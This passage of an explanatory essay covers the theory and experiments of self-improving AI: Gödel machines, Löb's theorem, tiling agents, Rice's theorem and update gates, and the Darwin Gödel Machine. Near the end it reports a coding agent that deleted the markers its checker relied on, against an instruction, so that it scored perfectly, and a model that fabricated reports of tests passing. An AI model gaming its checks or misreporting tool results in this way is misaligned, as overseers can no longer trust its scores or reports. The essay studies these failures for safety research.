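steps. In the sorting example, a search pays for itself if it takes less than about $2 \times 10^{11}$ steps. A technique with seven instructions that runs for 1,000 steps would take about $10^{10}$, which is well worth it. With nine instructions, the search would take about $10^{12}$ steps, the machine's whole remaining life. A program that writes a complete proof about a piece of software would probably be far longer than nine instructions.

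The target theorem does not include the steps spent searching for the proof, because by the time the machine has the proof, those steps are gone whether it switches or not. A machine could therefore spend 90 percent of its lifetime looking for a proof of a tiny improvement, and the switch would still count as globally optimal.

Schmidhuber replies that the machine can also improve its own proof searcher. Earlier designs by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had a fixed proof searcher, and Schmidhuber says their constant slowdowns are typically far more than a factor of $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine could prove that a faster searcher is better and adopt it, though its initial slow searcher would have to find that first proof. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which useful theorems designers should add as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

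Michael Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, objects that assuming a capable proof searcher "almost feels like cheating", because nearly all the difficulty lies there. A searcher that tries everything is short and easy to write, but it is hard to make one that finds anything useful in time. His objection therefore holds for any machine someone might want to use.

Language models could speed up this search. In Schmidhuber's formula, $P(w)$ can come from any source, and he allows for other kinds of initial searcher. If a trained model gave the nine-instruction technique a chance of one in a thousand instead of one in a billion, the search would shrink from $10^{12}$ steps to about a million, plus the computation needed to run the model. This would make provable improvements easier to find without increasing the number of improvements that can be proved.

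### Why uncertainty makes most useful changes unprovable

Schmidhuber argues that proofs can work in an uncertain world, because the axioms can include probability theory and the utility is an expected value. Researchers regularly prove results about learning methods in random environments. His example is an agent whose fridge is empty at 8:00 pm and whose shops close at 8:30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it should be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home.

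Whether such a proof exists depends on what the axioms contain. Suppose the machine considers a new learning rule for its solver. In world A the rule would raise the total reward from 100 to 120, and in world B it would lower it from 100 to 90. If world A has probability $q$, the expected gain is

$$20q - 10(1-q) = 30q - 10$$

which is positive when $q$ is above one third. If the axioms state only that the world is either A or B, the machine can't prove that the rule helps or that it hurts. If they set $q$ to one quarter, it can prove that the rule hurts on average. It might then run a small trial and get a result that is four times as likely in world A as in world B. Bayes' rule raises $q$ to 4/7, the expected gain becomes about 7, and the machine can prove that it should switch.

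So a Gödel machine can learn from experiments, but its conclusion about the new rule depends on both the evidence from the trial and the one quarter that somebody wrote into the axioms. Designers of a real system would face far more than two possible worlds. Broad axioms, such as the assumption that the world follows some computable probability distribution, include worlds where almost any change backfires. Narrower axioms make proofs easier but are more likely to be false. Schmidhuber suggests a prior that gives low probability to worlds that are hard to compute, but the searcher would still have to compare averages over all the remaining worlds, with and without the change.

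The most important changes in AI development are far from provable in this sense. Nobody knows how to prove, from a description of the hardware and the training text, that one optimizer will produce a better language model than another.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to pass up some useful changes, no matter how much computing power it has. Schmidhuber adds that in some artificial environments the machine never proves a target theorem.

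This is less of a problem for ordinary improvements than it may seem. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a routine contains a slow safety check that matters only if the conjecture is false. If the conjecture were true but unprovable from the machine's axioms, the machine could never prove that the check is useless for all numbers. But if the routine only handles 64-bit numbers, the machine needs the conjecture only up to $2^{64}$, which it can settle by trying every case. At a billion cases per second, this would take about 290 years, so the obstacle is computing time rather than Gödel's theorem.

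Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of its input-output behavior. A Gödel machine doesn't need such a procedure, because it looks for proofs about particular programs and ignores candidates for which it finds none.

Schmidhuber also writes that humans "cannot do much either" when no proof of a change's benefit exists. This is true only of humans who insist on a proof. Engineers adopt useful changes after testing them, and an AI system could do the same. Incompleteness therefore limits systems that require a proof before each change much more than it limits self-improvement in general.

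Löb's theorem creates a related difficulty when a machine must trust a successor's own proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found that an axiom allowing this trust could justify terrible decisions, but their proof failed when they used only ordinary set theory.

### Attempts to build one

In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical Gödel machine existed yet. By 2011 he and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, had built a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which a Gödel machine could run. The most detailed account of their progress is *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

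Steunebrink's system, Sleight, let programs read and change their own code, their variables, and the list of functions they were currently executing. Sleight divided the work into tiny blocks and allowed interruptions between blocks, which gave a program on an ordinary desktop computer about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. A program could easily cripple itself, but it couldn't crash the virtual machine.

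In some older languages, a program can inspect the interpreter that runs it, then the interpreter that runs that one, and so on without end. A machine like this has no bottom layer to describe in axioms, so Sleight used a single interpreter and a stack of saved states that imitated the other layers.

By October 2013, Steunebrink had a working platform for self-modifying programs, but not yet a machine that improved itself by proof. He considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved. He was still writing the hardware axioms, which encode the rules of the system in a form that a program running on it can reason about. He did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would work, and he expected trouble because they are usually designed for data that stay the same while they run. In a Gödel machine, the data include the prover's own changing state.

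He didn't expect that someone could program a Gödel machine and just wait for it to become intelligent. He thought developers would have to spend a lot of time interacting with their systems, testing and correcting them, and he was working on a separate project that took this approach.

Schmidhuber later worked on a version that relies on tests. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites the code around a language model and uses statistics to choose which versions to develop further. According to The Decoder, it takes this approach because formal proofs of long-term benefit are nearly impossible to implement in practice.

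### Language models and the "introspection threshold"

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) returns to the original design. It starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. A system would cross it if it could simulate its own operation from a complete description of itself.

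Their mathematics rests on Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any procedure $f$ that turns one program text into another and always finishes, there is a program $e$ such that

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

where $\varphi_e$ is the function that $e$ computes. In effect, $e$ can work with its own source code. Zhang and colleagues choose an $f$ that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the run, and writes a modified program.

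They prove that a program of this kind can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of changes. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and runs through all possible texts, so it shows what the program could become but gives no reason to expect improvement. The program can therefore overwrite any safety rule in its own source code, so developers would have to enforce such rules from outside. They also use Rice's theorem to prove that no evaluator can always tell whether a new program is better.

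To connect this with the Gödel machine, they replace the evaluator with one that accepts only a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and the modifying part with his proof searcher. The two systems then accept the same changes by definition, so their equivalence is not surprising. The optimality theorem carries over with its assumptions of consistent axioms and a given utility function, but the proofs are no easier to find.

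They also argue that complete self-modification requires a stored self-description and a part that can read it. In their proof, every change writes out a whole new program. But a program can edit one line of a file without reproducing the rest, so the argument doesn't obviously cover all self-modifying software.

The threshold is a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues review experiments on language models and find "quasi-introspection", meaning that the models have partial and unreliable knowledge of their own abilities. They find no good evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights. They think current models haven't crossed the threshold, but acknowledge that this doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

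Even if the conjecture is true, it may matter little for AI systems that build successors. The theorem about self-description assumes that nobody gives the system its own code. A coding agent at an AI company can open the training program as a file, change it, and train a new model without containing a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues would say this agent depends on outside support, but it could still produce a better successor.

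## Whether an agent can prove that its successor is trustworthy

A coding agent can produce a better model without proving anything about it. An AI system with its own goals would have more at stake, because a successor with different goals might resist correction. Researchers have therefore asked whether such a system could prove, before handing over control, that its successor will act as it should.

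### Why a self-improving system might want a proof

Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would tend to model its own operation, improve itself, and express its goals as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for its desirability. The system would then protect this function from modification. His example, in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess program that also has to play checkers. Once the two games compete for its time, it needs a way to weigh them, which a utility function provides. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives another reason to make the function explicit: a system can't redesign itself completely without a precise model of what the redesign is for.

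Omohundro predicted that AI systems would turn to explicit representation, at least for their goals. Such systems could still contain a lot of learned material. A utility function that counts paperclips takes one line, but the system also needs a way to recognise paperclips, which may well be a trained network. His argument concerns systems that reason well and can rebuild themselves, so it gives little basis for predicting when this would happen.

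Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, put the emphasis on certainty. He pictured an AI system that rewrites itself a great many times, and argued that its original goals would survive only if every rewrite preserved them with near-certainty. If each rewrite independently has a probability $p$ of spoiling the goals, the chance that they survive $N$ rewrites is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance that a billion rewrites all succeed is about $e^{-1000}$, or practically zero. For a 99 percent chance that they all succeed, the risk per rewrite has to be about 1 in 100 billion. Showing that by testing would take hundreds of billions of independent tests of each rewrite without a failure, whereas a single proof could cover every case.

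On this view, an AI system about to build a stronger one has much the same alignment problem that people have with AI. One reader of *For the Record* expected the first human-level systems to hesitate for this reason, and added that they could meanwhile move to new hardware and run at scale without changing their design much. Waiting is less attractive if a competitor won't wait, and a system that just does what its developers ask has no reason of its own to delay. But a system that wanted to keep its goals would value a guarantee that its successor would share them, and mathematical logic is the obvious place to look for one.

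### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write $\Box P$ for the statement "$T$ proves $P$". This is itself a statement that $T$ can express, because proofs can be encoded as numbers. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

The statement $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means that if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true. People who use $T$ assume this for every $P$, but according to the theorem, $T$ can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ only when it can also prove $P$.

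The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself. Gödel's method makes it possible to write an $L$ for which $T$ proves

$$L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow P)$$

so that $L$ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then $P$". Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.

1. If $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L \rightarrow P$, because the two are equivalent.
2. If $T$ proves $L$, it can also prove that it does so, by checking the proof. So it proves $\Box L$.
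3. From these two results, $T$ can derive $P$. All of this reasoning can take place inside $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box P$.
4. Combined with the assumption, this gives $\Box L \rightarrow P$.
5. But that is what $L$ means, so $T$ proves $L$.
6. Since $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L$, and by line 4 it proves $P$.

When $P$ is "0 = 1", $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means that $T$ doesn't prove 0 = 1, or equivalently that $T$ is consistent. If $T$ could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

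### Why an agent can't vouch for its equal

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents approve the next ones in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most direct way of formalizing this in logic.

Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving in $T$ that it is safe. A wants to replace itself with B, which follows the same rule and uses the same $T$, but finds proofs a thousand times faster. A can read B's code, so for any action $b$ it can prove

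$$\text{B takes } b \rightarrow \Box\,\text{safe}(b)$$

What A needs before it may build B is

$$\text{B takes } b \rightarrow \text{safe}(b)$$

A still has to prove in $T$ that $\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \rightarrow \text{safe}(b)$, meaning that action $b$ is safe if $T$ proves it is. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this implication only for actions that it already proves safe. A would therefore have to find a safety proof for every action that B might take, which is the work it wanted B to do. If $T$ proved the implication for all actions, it would prove that every action is safe. If it also proved that some action, such as setting fire to the laboratory, is not safe, it would be inconsistent.

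A could try to adopt the link as an axiom. If the axiom covers everything provable in the new, enlarged system, including proofs that use the axiom, then Löb's theorem applies to that system and it proves 0 = 1. An axiom that covers only the old system causes no such trouble. This gives a ladder of systems:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \text{"whatever } T_n \text{ proves is true"}$$

An agent that uses $T_3$ can trust one that uses $T_2$, which can trust one that uses $T_1$, which can trust one that uses $T_0$. The last agent can't in the same way approve a successor that relies on $T_0$. Each successor may be much faster and know more about the world, but it has to use a weaker logic than its parent.

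Starting higher doesn't remove the limit. Logicians can extend the ladder past all the finite levels to a level $\omega$, from which an agent can trust every $T_n$. But its first successor must use some particular $T_n$, and from there only $n$ levels remain. Designers could start at level one billion and probably never run out of levels, and the statements lost at each step would hardly ever matter for engineering. The ladder is unsatisfying mainly because it seems wrong that an agent should have to trust its own reasoning less with every improvement.

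Limiting an agent's computing power doesn't avoid the problem either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length.

### Weaker kinds of trust

One proposal, called parametric polymorphism, has all agents use the same axioms, which mention a number $\kappa$ without giving its value. When a successor proves something about $\kappa$, its parent may conclude the same thing about $\kappa - 1$. The logic no longer gets visibly weaker from one agent to the next. But as a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out, the approach leads the agents to the odd belief that the chain of successors must end, because some distant agent will find that $\kappa$ is too small and fail to build another.

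More permissive schemes let every agent trust the next one without limit. Fallenstein and Soares showed that this can lead to what they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make sure that a button gets pressed, but it doesn't matter when. The agent reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed. It trusts such proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed and doesn't press it. Each successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. With no deadline, each agent's confidence rests only on the next agent's confidence. A deadline would prevent this, because the last agent before it couldn't pass the task on.

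*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the resulting dilemma. An agent that only models its successor's decisions can't rule out a bad decision unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent than the agent. The strongest ways of adding trust make the logic inconsistent, and weaker ones can lead to endless delay. In the post's model, each agent in a chain can quit, continue or explode. An agent's trust in itself fails if it has to consider exploding before it has a correct statement of what continuing would do.

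### Trusting a successor without predicting it

A needs general trust in B because it can't foresee what B will do. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess program could play as well as it does. People can still expect the program to win, because they know how it chooses its moves. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares apply this idea to an agent reasoning about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that people can't predict in detail what minds smarter than their own would do.

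In Vingean reflection, an agent reasons about its successor from general facts about how the successor chooses, without predicting particular actions. A good theory of successors should make this possible, but stating that requirement doesn't yet provide a way to meet it. An agent could avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem by working out all of its successor's actions in advance, but then the successor would have nothing to add.

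Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong didn't show that agents that reason this way trust their successors. A draft from the same year by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others described a system that can hold accurate beliefs about its own probabilities to within any margin of error, though never exactly, but no computer could run it.

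In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced logical induction, a method that a computer could in principle use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Someone who can't compute the trillionth digit of π, for example, should give each possible digit a probability of about one tenth. Probabilities are usually considered sound if no bookmaker can offer a set of bets that is certain to make money from someone who bets according to them. But this test assumes that both sides know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, which a reasoner with limited time doesn't.

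Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement. They treat the probability of each statement as a market price, which changes day by day as a theorem prover settles more statements. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the prices for "this digit is a 7" stayed near 0.3 for a long series of digits, about a tenth of which are 7s. A simple trader could keep profiting by betting against them, so the prices have to move towards 0.1. In the long run, a logical inductor also trusts its own later beliefs. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 percent, it already gives that statement at least about 90 percent. This is a weaker version of the link that A was missing.

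Gaining this trust means giving up certainty and most guarantees about any particular moment. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". At any time, the inductor also assigns probabilities to only a finite number of statements, and a statement that lists all its current beliefs is too long to be one of them. This makes it hard for an agent to plan for what it might come to believe. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified version that deals with this problem, but Demski and colleagues list several other problems that remain.

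Confidence of 99.99 percent in each rewrite would also fall well short of what Yudkowsky asked for. If failures are again independent, an agent's goals would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 rewrites.

### Recent work on tiling

Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. This definition does not mention proofs. Their agents maximise expected utility, and for such agents the decision rule matters a great deal.

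Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 = 45 \text{ dollars}$$

After heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that takes the result into account will refuse. If this agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become one that pays, so its decision rule does not tile. An agent that uses updateless decision theory avoids this problem by taking the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

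In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on what it does and not on how it is written. For any plan that includes a self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without one, and by assumption the two are equally good. Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because one huge calculation settles everything in advance and the agent never has to trust a later decision.

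In their main result, the agent chooses one response at a time. It knows which rule it will follow later, but not what the rule will recommend, as Vingean reflection requires. The theorem needs strong assumptions. A self-modification may change the response to exactly one observation, and it may not cause further self-modifications. Before knowing what its later choice will be, the agent must also know how good that choice will be, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move without knowing the move.

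*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the last assumption, so that the agent may misjudge both the value of the best action and which action is best, as long as these errors shrink over time. One step limits the damage from a mistaken description of the later choice. Suppose utilities range from 0 to 1, and let $C$ and $C'$ be two descriptions that coincide whenever some event $G$ happens. Then

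$$E[u \mid C] \le E[u \mid C'] + P(\text{not } G \mid C) + P(\text{not } G \mid C')$$

If $G$ fails 1 percent of the time under each description, replacing one description with the other changes the expected utility by at most 0.02. An agent with only approximate knowledge of itself can therefore still approximately trust itself. If the best option isn't clearly better than the others, this result holds only on average over time.

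These theorems are still far from describing a system that someone could build. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and expect some limits on self-modification to remain even in realistic versions. A learning agent can't find out whether a change that affects it forever was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

### Rice's theorem

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about a successor that relies on the same logic. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies whatever logic the successor uses. It shows that no algorithm can correctly check every program for a behavioral property that some programs have and others lack.

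No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the launch code. For any program M, we can write a new program Q that runs M with its output hidden and then prints the code. Q prints the code exactly when M stops, so a perfect checker could determine whether any M stops by checking the corresponding Q. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every M.

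Some programs are still easy to check. If M is a single line that prints "hello", anyone can see that M stops and that Q is unsafe.

### A gate for proposed updates

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to automated acceptance rules. An AI system proposes an update, and a program called a gate accepts or rejects it. The gate might be a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer, but it must always reach a decision. Moser and colleagues ask for a gate that is sound, meaning that it accepts only improvements, and complete, meaning that it accepts every improvement.

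They prove that no gate is both, even with a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current program $p$ outputs 0, so its score is 0. The proposed update $q$ runs the gate $V$ on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

$$q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V \text{ accepts } q \\ 1 & \text{if } V \text{ rejects } q \end{cases}$$

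By Kleene's recursion theorem, for every gate there is an update $q$ that is no better than $p$ if the gate accepts it and better than $p$ if the gate rejects it.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add a concrete update that defeats the gate, much as AI systems exploit their tests. They also prove that the gate can't avoid the problem by looking for just one improvement instead of judging every proposal. No search program can reliably find an improvement in every list that contains one, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list. Randomness doesn't help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes the fatal update harder to find, but the update still exists. The three main theorems have machine-checked proofs in Lean.

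The result is only a limited obstacle to self-improvement, because developers rarely need a gate that accepts every improvement. A gate that rejects $q$ misses one peculiar program but can still be sound. A gate that accepts only updates with a valid proof of improvement, as in a Gödel machine, is sound by construction, though Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorems cover only programs, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person. Such a gate still isn't guaranteed to be sound and complete, because people can misjudge updates.

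Limiting time restores both properties for a more modest measure. Suppose the gate counts only what a program does within $T$ steps and considers only a fixed number of proposals. It can then run each proposal for $T$ steps and pick one that scores higher than the current program. The construction of $q$ no longer works, because $q$ would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which would take more than $T$ steps.

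The gate is now right about the bounded score, which may differ from the score that matters. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that shows how far the two can drift apart. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

| Update | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the program fast on one more task but makes it give up on another that it used to solve slowly. The gate correctly reports progress every time, yet the program loses half of its abilities. This can happen even if no proposal is designed to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss in this example. This is probably a more useful warning than the impossibility theorems for developers who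 accept models based on test scores.

### Choosing successors that are easy to check

The theorems of Rice and of Moser and colleagues concern checkers that must handle any program they are given. But a designer can choose what to build, and so can avoid programs that are hard to check.

The Collatz procedure halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. The Collatz conjecture states that repeating this eventually produces 1 from any positive whole number, but nobody has proved it. If a controller runs the procedure on each input and responds only when it reaches 1, nobody can currently prove that the controller always responds. A designer who needs such a proof can make the controller stop the procedure after 1,000 steps and respond anyway. The proof is then trivial and doesn't depend on the conjecture.

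The same approach works for many limits on behaviour. If every command to a motor passes through a final line that reduces any value above 5 to 5, the command never exceeds 5, however complicated the rest of the program is. A designer can prove this once for a whole family of successors, as long as none of them can change or bypass the final line. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a general rule of this kind for programs that modify themselves. Each modification would have to carry a proof, so that the whole system keeps certain properties as its code changes. She argues that progress in verification and in language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

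This only partly avoids the problem. It works for properties that someone can state and that a small, simple part of the system can enforce, such as a limit on motor commands. It doesn't help show that a successor is wiser than its predecessor or shares its goals, and it leaves open whether comparable proofs are possible for a large trained network. A restriction can also rule out the better design. An AI system choosing between a successor it can verify and a more capable one it can't may face the same commercial pressure as its developers.

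### Do engineers need such proofs?

Engineers use compilers to build new compilers without first proving that arithmetic is consistent. People also predict their own future behaviour fairly well without formal logic. Critics of this research infer that the Löbian obstacle arises from modelling agents as theorem provers, and that a capable AI system would judge a successor much as engineers judge a tool.

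Defenders reply that engineers can usually repair a tool after it fails, but can't rely on doing so with an AI system that changes itself a billion times with nobody watching. They doubt that ordinary judgement could make each change safe enough. But the calculation behind this demand assumes that no failure ever gets repaired. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, and a separate monitor catches and reverses all but one in a million of those failures, the risk of an uncorrected failure is 1 in a trillion per rewrite, ten times lower than the target of 1 in 100 billion. A monitor can catch bugs in a compiler this way, but it is much less clear that it would catch a change of goals in a successor that has a reason to hide it.

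Some critics suggest requiring a safety proof with every modification. Research on tiling started with this requirement, but the modified program will itself rely on proofs that its predecessor hasn't checked. A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests that the first agent check only that its successor never acts without a proof of safety in $T$ and never builds an agent without the same two restrictions. An agent can verify this from the successor's code without proving that $T$ is right, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it.

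The people who choose $T$ then have to trust it on other grounds, as mathematicians do with their everyday axioms. The agents could never replace $T$ with a better logic, and the commenter asks whether that drawback is too severe. It would be too severe for a system meant to justify every part of itself from within, but it is minor for a developer who can choose the proof checker and keep it outside the AI system's control.

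## The Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests changes instead of proving them

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, and such proofs are hard to find. Language models have made it practical to test changes instead. A model can read a program, including the one it runs in, and change it. Researchers can then check whether the changed program does better on a set of test problems.

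### How the machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to coding agents. A coding agent here is a language model plus the Python code around it, which contains its prompts, tools and workflow. The system rewrites only the Python code, and the model's weights stay fixed.

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" gives up on proofs on the grounds that it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. Its example is a tool that lets the agent run tests. This looks like an obvious improvement, but whether it helps depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. To prove that the tool helps, someone would have to state as axioms how the model responds to tools, and nobody can determine that from its weights.

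The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. It was also the first entry in an archive. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system draws a parent at random from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, worded like a feature request.
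3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Its score affects how often it becomes a parent itself, and at the end the researchers take the agent with the highest score. If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to

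$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has four offspring gets a selection weight of 0.10, while one that solves 20 percent and has none gets 0.047. The weaker agent is therefore still about half as likely as the stronger one to become the next parent.

### Scores, comparisons and cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with parts of the design removed. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

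| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system, best agent | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, once an agent makes a bad change, every later agent inherits it. Some ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

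The row in which the starting agent makes all the changes tests whether self-improvement matters. Agents that got better at coding also seemed to get better at changing agents, since 51.3 percent of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent made the changes. But a score of 50 percent on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent.

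The Polyglot score of 38.0 comes from 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the same agent solved 30.7 percent, while the starting agent's score barely changed, from 14.0 to 14.2. A drop like this is expected when someone picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the highest score usually reflects a little luck as well as ability.

The improvements are ordinary software engineering. One agent had a tool that overwrote whole files, and replaced it with a tool that swaps an exact piece of text and makes no change if that text occurs more than once. Many of the later successful agents descend from this agent. Others were changed to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0 percent of the same SWE-bench tasks, so the Darwin Gödel Machine roughly matched human designers there. On Polyglot, it clearly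 beat Aider, a popular coding agent.

Some of the changes carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini was hardly better than the starting agent when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, and the starting agent solved 32.0 percent. Much of its gain with o3-mini probably came from making up for that model's weaknesses.

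One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Testing a single agent on 60 tasks cost $350. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code. If each of those was tested at that price, about $14,000, most of the total, went to checking whether the changes had worked.

This system improved its explicit part, the agent's code, while the learned part, the language model, stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues would like future agents to rewrite the training scripts of their own language models, but left this out because training is expensive. An agent that did this would still be writing code to produce a trained network, and testing each new version would mean paying for a training run in addition to the $350.

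### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the system on another problem, which was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool when it hadn't. This happened when the model's input got very long. In one case it wrote a command to run six tests, then a made-up report that all six had passed, without running anything.

To measure this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point for producing no imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model.

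After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 by detecting and removing fake tool calls. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checker found no fake tool calls because the log had no markers, but the model could still make up tool results.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. Hiding them wasn't enough, because the checker relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. Writing the log from outside that code would have stopped this particular trick. Testing on more tasks would not have helped, because the agent would have scored 2.0 on those too.

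The trick was easy to see in the code, but it still raised the score, as with the Eurisko rule that got credit for other rules' successes. A test used to decide which changes to accept can therefore fail in two ways. If the test is noisy, a useless change can pass by luck, and better statistics help with that. If it measures the wrong thing, a useless change can pass every time, however good the statistics are.

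### Gödel Agent and the later machines

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a forerunner that worked without an archive. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, let a language model inspect and change its own program while it was running. The agent could read its code from memory, measure its performance, overwrite functions, and call itself again with the new code. In simplified notation, one step of Yin and colleagues' method is

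$$(S_{\text{new}},\; M_{\text{new}}) = M(S,\; M,\; \text{score},\; \text{goal})$$

where $S$ is the method for solving tasks and $M$ is the method for improving. Because $M$ also produces its own replacement, the agent can change how it improves itself as well as how it solves tasks.

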